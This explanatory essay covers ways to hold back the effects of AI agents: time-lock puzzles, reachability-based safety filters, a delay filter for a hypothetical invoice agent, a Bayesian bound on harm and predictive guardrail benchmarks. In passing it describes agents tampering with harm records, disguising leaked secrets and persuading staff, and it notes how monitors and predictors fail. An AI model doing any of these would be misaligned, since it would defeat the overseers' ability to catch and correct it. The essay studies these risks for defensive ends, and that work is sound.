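A held payment needs a last check before it goes out, but such a check can be too sensitive, as Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. In their example, an agent tries to put a saved dataset into use. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the dataset's version number, but only the failed validation makes the action unsafe. A check that reacts to any new version blocks the agent in both cases. By the same reasoning, the company should restart its hold when a supplier's bank account changes, but not when somebody corrects the supplier's telephone number.

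### Delays built into the outcome

In all these systems, somebody has to hold back the effect. Cryptographers have tried to do without that person by making a message unreadable until enough time has passed. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, mention a homeowner who gives her lender a series of encrypted digital cash payments. One payment becomes readable, and so usable, at the start of each month.

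Encrypting the message with a key short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility works badly as a delay. A thousand computers can divide the keys among them and finish about a thousand times sooner, and one computer might happen to try the right key early. Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra computers hardly help.

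They chose repeated squaring. The creator of the puzzle multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n. To delay the message by T seconds against a solver who can do S squarings per second, the creator sets

t = T × S.

The solver starts with a published number a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The result, a^(2^t) mod n, unlocks the key to the message.

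The creator can get the same result quickly by using the secret primes. She divides 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1), takes the remainder e, and calculates a^e mod n. If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. With a = 2 and t = 10, the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. Anyone can factor 77, but factoring the product of two sufficiently large primes takes far longer than the squarings.

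The puzzle is designed to meet something like the coverage requirement. Its creator chooses numbers large enough that other routes to the message, such as factoring n or guessing the key, are slower than squaring. She also has to destroy p and q, since anyone who obtained them could use her shortcut.

The puzzle's serious drawback as a safeguard is that nobody can cancel the release once the creator has published it, even if a reviewer discovers a problem. Solving it also requires a computer to work continuously for the whole delay, and if the solver starts five years late, the message comes out years late.

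Rivest and colleagues therefore propose using trusted agents instead, who each publish a secret at an agreed time. The owner splits the key into shares, one for each agent, and a chosen number of shares can rebuild it. With five agents and a threshold of three, two dishonest agents can't release the message early, and the message survives if two agents disappear. Rivest and colleagues prefer this method when the timing must be exact. A bank that holds a payment is also a trusted agent, with the added power to cancel the payment.

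### The puzzle that was meant to last 35 years

In 1999, the computer science laboratory at MIT sealed a time capsule and tied its opening to a time-lock puzzle called LCS35. Ronald Rivest designed the puzzle to take 35 years to solve, and he explains the calculation in a later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second. He assumed that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012, making them about 13 times faster, and 7.5% faster each year after that, making them five times faster again. Over the 35 years, this came to about 80 trillion squarings.

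Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished them in April 2019, 20 years after the puzzle was set. According to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), the computation took three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives three and a half years. ScienceBlogs (2019) reports that Fabrot used a single processor core in his home computer and a free software library for arithmetic. A second team finished in May after only two months of computation, using an FPGA, a chip that can be configured for a particular calculation.

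Rivest remarks that the estimate was within a factor of two. That is true of the 20 years that elapsed, but most of them had passed before Fabrot began. Someone who started in 2019 with the second team's equipment would have faced a delay of two months instead of 35 years.

Rivest's prediction went wrong because he underestimated how fast the squarings could be done. Fabrot's computer did about 780,000 a second, and the second team's chip did about 15 million. Under Rivest's assumptions, a computer of those years would have done around 60,000. Rivest had measured a program written in Java, which is not especially fast for this work, so better software probably accounts for part of Fabrot's extra speed.

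The estimate assumed the wrong time per squaring. The number of squarings was right, and nobody had found a way to skip any. The company made the same kind of mistake when it relied on an employee taking 30 hours to pay an invoice. A hold timed by the bank's clock doesn't depend on such an estimate.

LCS35 also had no way to alert MIT that someone was working on the puzzle. Fabrot told only close friends what he was doing, and Rivest didn't know about the attempt. If opening the capsule had been dangerous, MIT would have had no warning until the solution arrived by email. Rivest has since issued a new puzzle, which MIT expects to take at least 15 years.

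### Filters that step in at the last safe moment

A hold needs a commit point that somebody controls. Without one, the company has to predict which actions could lead to the outcome and stop those. Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars do this with a safety filter, a program that checks each command from the main controller and replaces any that would make an accident unavoidable.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From 100 kilometres an hour, it needs about 48 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres away, it has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. From 50 kilometres an hour, it needs only about 12 metres, so at the same distance it can still stop in time.

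*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes this with two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the accident has happened:

F = {s : ℓ(s) < 0}.

Here s is the state of the system, such as the car's position and speed, and ℓ(s) is its safety margin. The unsafe set also includes every state from which the system will end up in F even with the best possible control. Every other state is safe, at least if the controller reacts correctly from then on. Working out these sets is called reachability analysis.

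According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter has three parts: a monitor that checks whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that switches to the fallback when the action fails the check. The system remains safe if it starts in a state that the fallback can keep safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the check. Switching filters act only at the boundary of the safe set, so a driver who stays well away from the wall never notices them. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies such a filter to motor racing, where constant interference would spoil the driving.

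According to *Physical AI* (2026), these guarantees require recent estimates of the system's state with justified margins of error, corrections that the system can carry out, and a fallback in case the calculation fails.

### A filter for delays

The company could adapt this method to its invoice agent, though the version here is an illustration, not a published design. Just as a car's filter checks whether the car can still avoid the accident, the company has to check whether its reviewers can still stop the payment if the agent takes the fastest route.

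Let m(x) be the shortest time in which the agent could make the money leave from situation x if nobody intervened. The filter holds a proposed action a if

m(x after a) < W.

Payments that the reviewers are already examining do not count, because each one would otherwise freeze the rest of the agent's work as the payment's release approached.

Suppose the main bank holds all payments for 24 hours but the second bank refuses to. The instructions for using the second account are in a shared folder that the agent has not opened yet.

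| Proposed action | Earliest loss afterwards | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | 25 hours | Allow |
| Submit a transfer at the main bank | 24 hours | Allow |
| Ask an employee to pay | 32 hours, or 25 by transfer | Allow |
| Open the folder | 3 hours | Hold |

Opening a folder moves no money, so a gate that checks only payments would allow it. The filter holds this action because the agent could then pay the forger in 3 hours, and the reviewers need 12. The filter allows the submitted transfer because the bank will hold it long enough for the reviewers to act.

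If the reviewers approve access to the folder, the agent crosses the boundary. The money could then leave within 3 hours whatever the agent does next, so the filter would hold even the agent's routine emails. The company could avoid this by approving access only if it also places a 9-hour hold on payments from the second account, which brings the route back to 12 hours. If the agent had already read the folder before the company installed the filter, the company would have to add that hold at once.

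The fallback is simpler than a car's, because the agent can leave the invoice unpaid, at the cost of a late-payment penalty. Calculating m(x) is harder than for a car, which obeys known physical laws, because the company has to know that the second account exists and guess how fast an agent could use it.

Random simulation helps less here than it does in robotics. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that simulates many random continuations of a robot's movement and intervenes only when a safe continuation is unlikely. If the sample misses a safe continuation, the filter may brake unnecessarily. A company that simulated an agent's next steps would be looking for dangerous continuations instead. If its sample missed the one fast route to a payment, the company would let the agent proceed.

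### A bound on the probability of harm

When the company can't calculate what will happen, it could hold any action that it estimates is too likely to cause harm, but the estimate may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the risk of harm when several theories about the world still fit the evidence.

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, it may outvote the correct member, but if it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate will be at least as high as the true probability.

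Some theories are more credible than others, and it is always possible to construct an absurd one that predicts disaster. The method therefore gives each theory a posterior probability, which combines how plausible the theory was at the start with how well it has predicted the data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

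Take three invented theories about why a supplier's invoice names a new bank account:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that paying causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 70% | 1% |
| Somebody made a clerical error | 25% | 10% |
| The invoice is forged | 5% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 7.7%. The choice of α determines whether the bound accounts for forgery. With α = 0.1, the third-ranked theory needs a probability of at least 10% to be kept, so the method drops the forgery theory and the bound is 10%. With α = 0.04, the method keeps it and the bound is 90%.

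Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (the true theory's probability before any data),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true risk, at any time. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it observes. But the true theory has to be on the list. If it started with a probability of one half, α = 0.04 gives a guarantee of almost 92%. If it started at one in ten, the guarantee drops to almost 60%. With thousands of theories, α may have to be so small that the method keeps nearly all of them, including the alarming ones.

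They tested the idea in a simple game. A simulated player chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and tried to earn as much as possible. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable options were also dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected hardly anything and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

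Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities did badly when it allowed every action with a risk of up to 10%. If an agent takes twenty-five actions that each have a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. A company that sets a risk threshold for each payment has to work out how much total risk that threshold allows over a day.

The researchers list several problems that remain before anyone could use the bound in practice. The calculations are too large for realistic theories, and a neural network that approximates them may make dangerous mistakes. An agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator or interfere with the records of harm, for example by making the company's books look balanced after the money has gone. Data alone cannot distinguish the theory "this causes a loss" from the theory "this causes a recorded loss" as long as the records are accurate.

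The bound suits holds better than outright refusals, because an overcautious hold only delays a genuine payment until a reviewer has looked at it.

### World models and verifiers

The bound is one possible part of a larger research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to show that their systems are safe, as builders of critical infrastructure already must. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the approach has three components:

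- A world model describes how actions affect the world. It may include several competing theories.
- A safety specification defines which states of the world are unacceptable.
- A verifier checks whether an action or a whole policy would violate the specification.

For the invoice agent, the world model would cover the company's accounts, staff and banks. The specification might be that no money is sent to an unverified account within 12 hours of an alert. The verifier could be the planning test that searches the world model for unheld routes to a payment, so it would be only as reliable as that model.

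Most predictive systems built since then offer tests instead of proofs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for agents that operate a computer. In one of its examples, an agent changes the computer's version of Python to get a project running, which looks harmless but breaks other services that depend on the old version. Before each action, the system describes the next screen and the likely long-term effects, and compares both with a list of safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to propose a different action.

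Chen, Liao and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that look only at the present. They avoid simulating many steps ahead because they consider it unreliable on real websites and devices. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that operate mobile phones.

A later comparison is less encouraging. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models under three conditions: without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with a gate that blocked actions the predictor considered unsafe. On a set of digital office tasks, they scored safety and task completion from 0 to 100:

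| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models on these tasks, while advice made two of them less safe. On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one model, Gemini. On the office tasks, the gate also required processing about 6.3 times as much text as running without prediction, which makes the agent more expensive to run.

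Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the gains came from accurate predictions. They replaced the explanations that Qwen received with irrelevant text, and its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions completely, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to do harm, so some of the apparent benefit of prediction may come from interrupting the agent.

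The predictors also became less reliable over longer horizons, and those with high overall accuracy were often poor at spotting risky actions. This is a problem for any filter based on W. Route D has about 20 steps, but the study tested predictions at most six steps ahead. A company that relied on such a predictor might recognise the payment but not the significance of opening the folder.

### Which outcomes can people hold?

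Where the company can hold the effect itself, it needs much less foresight. Four conditions have to be met:

1. People can describe the outcome well enough to recognise it.
2. They can see it coming before it is final.
3. It has to pass through only a few commit points.
4. Somebody controls those points and is willing to hold the effect there.

Payments meet them fairly well, while other outcomes do so to different degrees:

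| Outcome | Description | Visible before it is final | Commit points | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Clear | Yes, at the bank | One for each account | Banks |
| Deletion of data | Clear | Yes, if erasure has a waiting period | Each store and its backups | Whoever runs the storage |
| Disclosure of information | Partly clear | Sometimes | Many | The company, for its own network |
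| Persuasion | Vague | Rarely | One for each person | Nobody else |

Payments are harder to hold when the money can leave in other forms, for example if an agent gives a supplier a discount or signs a contract. The contract needs its own commit point, such as a signature that only a manager can provide.

Deletion is a good candidate for a hold because a storage system can mark a file as deleted and keep the contents for 30 days. But the agent could also destroy a file by replacing its contents with zeros or by encrypting it and losing the key. The company has to define the outcome as the loss of every usable copy, and keep earlier versions whenever a file changes. It also has to protect the backups from the agent, because the 30-day wait for the original offers little protection if the agent can delete the backups immediately.

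Disclosure is harder to gate. An agent that has read a secret can paraphrase it, translate it or hide it in an ordinary-looking document. Reviewers can hold outgoing emails, but the same information may leave in a web search, a shared calendar or a telephone call. The company can reduce the number of commit points by sending all network traffic through one gateway, though the gateway will not recognise every disguised secret. Holding the agent's access to the secret may be safer, because once the agent has the information, it may disclose it within seconds. The filter held the folder for the same reason.

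Persuasion fails nearly every condition. It is hard to tell when a message has changed somebody's mind, and that may happen before any reviewer sees the message. A company could hold all the agent's messages for 12 hours, but the agent would then be almost useless for conversation, and reviewers might find the messages just as persuasive.

Holding an outcome guards against persuasion only when the persuasion is a route to that outcome. When the agent persuades an employee to pay the invoice, the company does not need to detect the persuasion, because the bank will hold the payment anyway. But if the harm is that the employee now believes something false, there is no later step to hold.

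### The cost of review

Suppose a large company's agents produce 10,000 effects a day, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and the company holds 1% of them for review. At ten minutes each, the 100 reviews take about 17 staff hours a day. Holding 5% would take about 83 hours.

Seventeen hours is slightly more than two reviewers can provide in a day. Working eight hours each without a break, they would finish 96 reviews and leave four for the next day. After 20 working days, 80 effects would be waiting, which is most of a day's work for the two of them. A 12-hour hold could then expire before anyone looked at the effect.

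The remaining 9,900 effects go out without review, so the company also needs to know how much risk it accepts on each of them. Even if each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful effect would be about 63% every day. To lower that figure, the company needs more reviewers or a better way of choosing which 1% to review.

The company can reduce the reviewers' work without losing the time to respond. It can hold all payments to new accounts automatically and ask people to examine only those above a certain amount or with other warning signs. Holding a payment takes no staff time, and if the supplier reports a forged invoice the next morning, the company can still cancel the payment even if nobody had chosen it for review.
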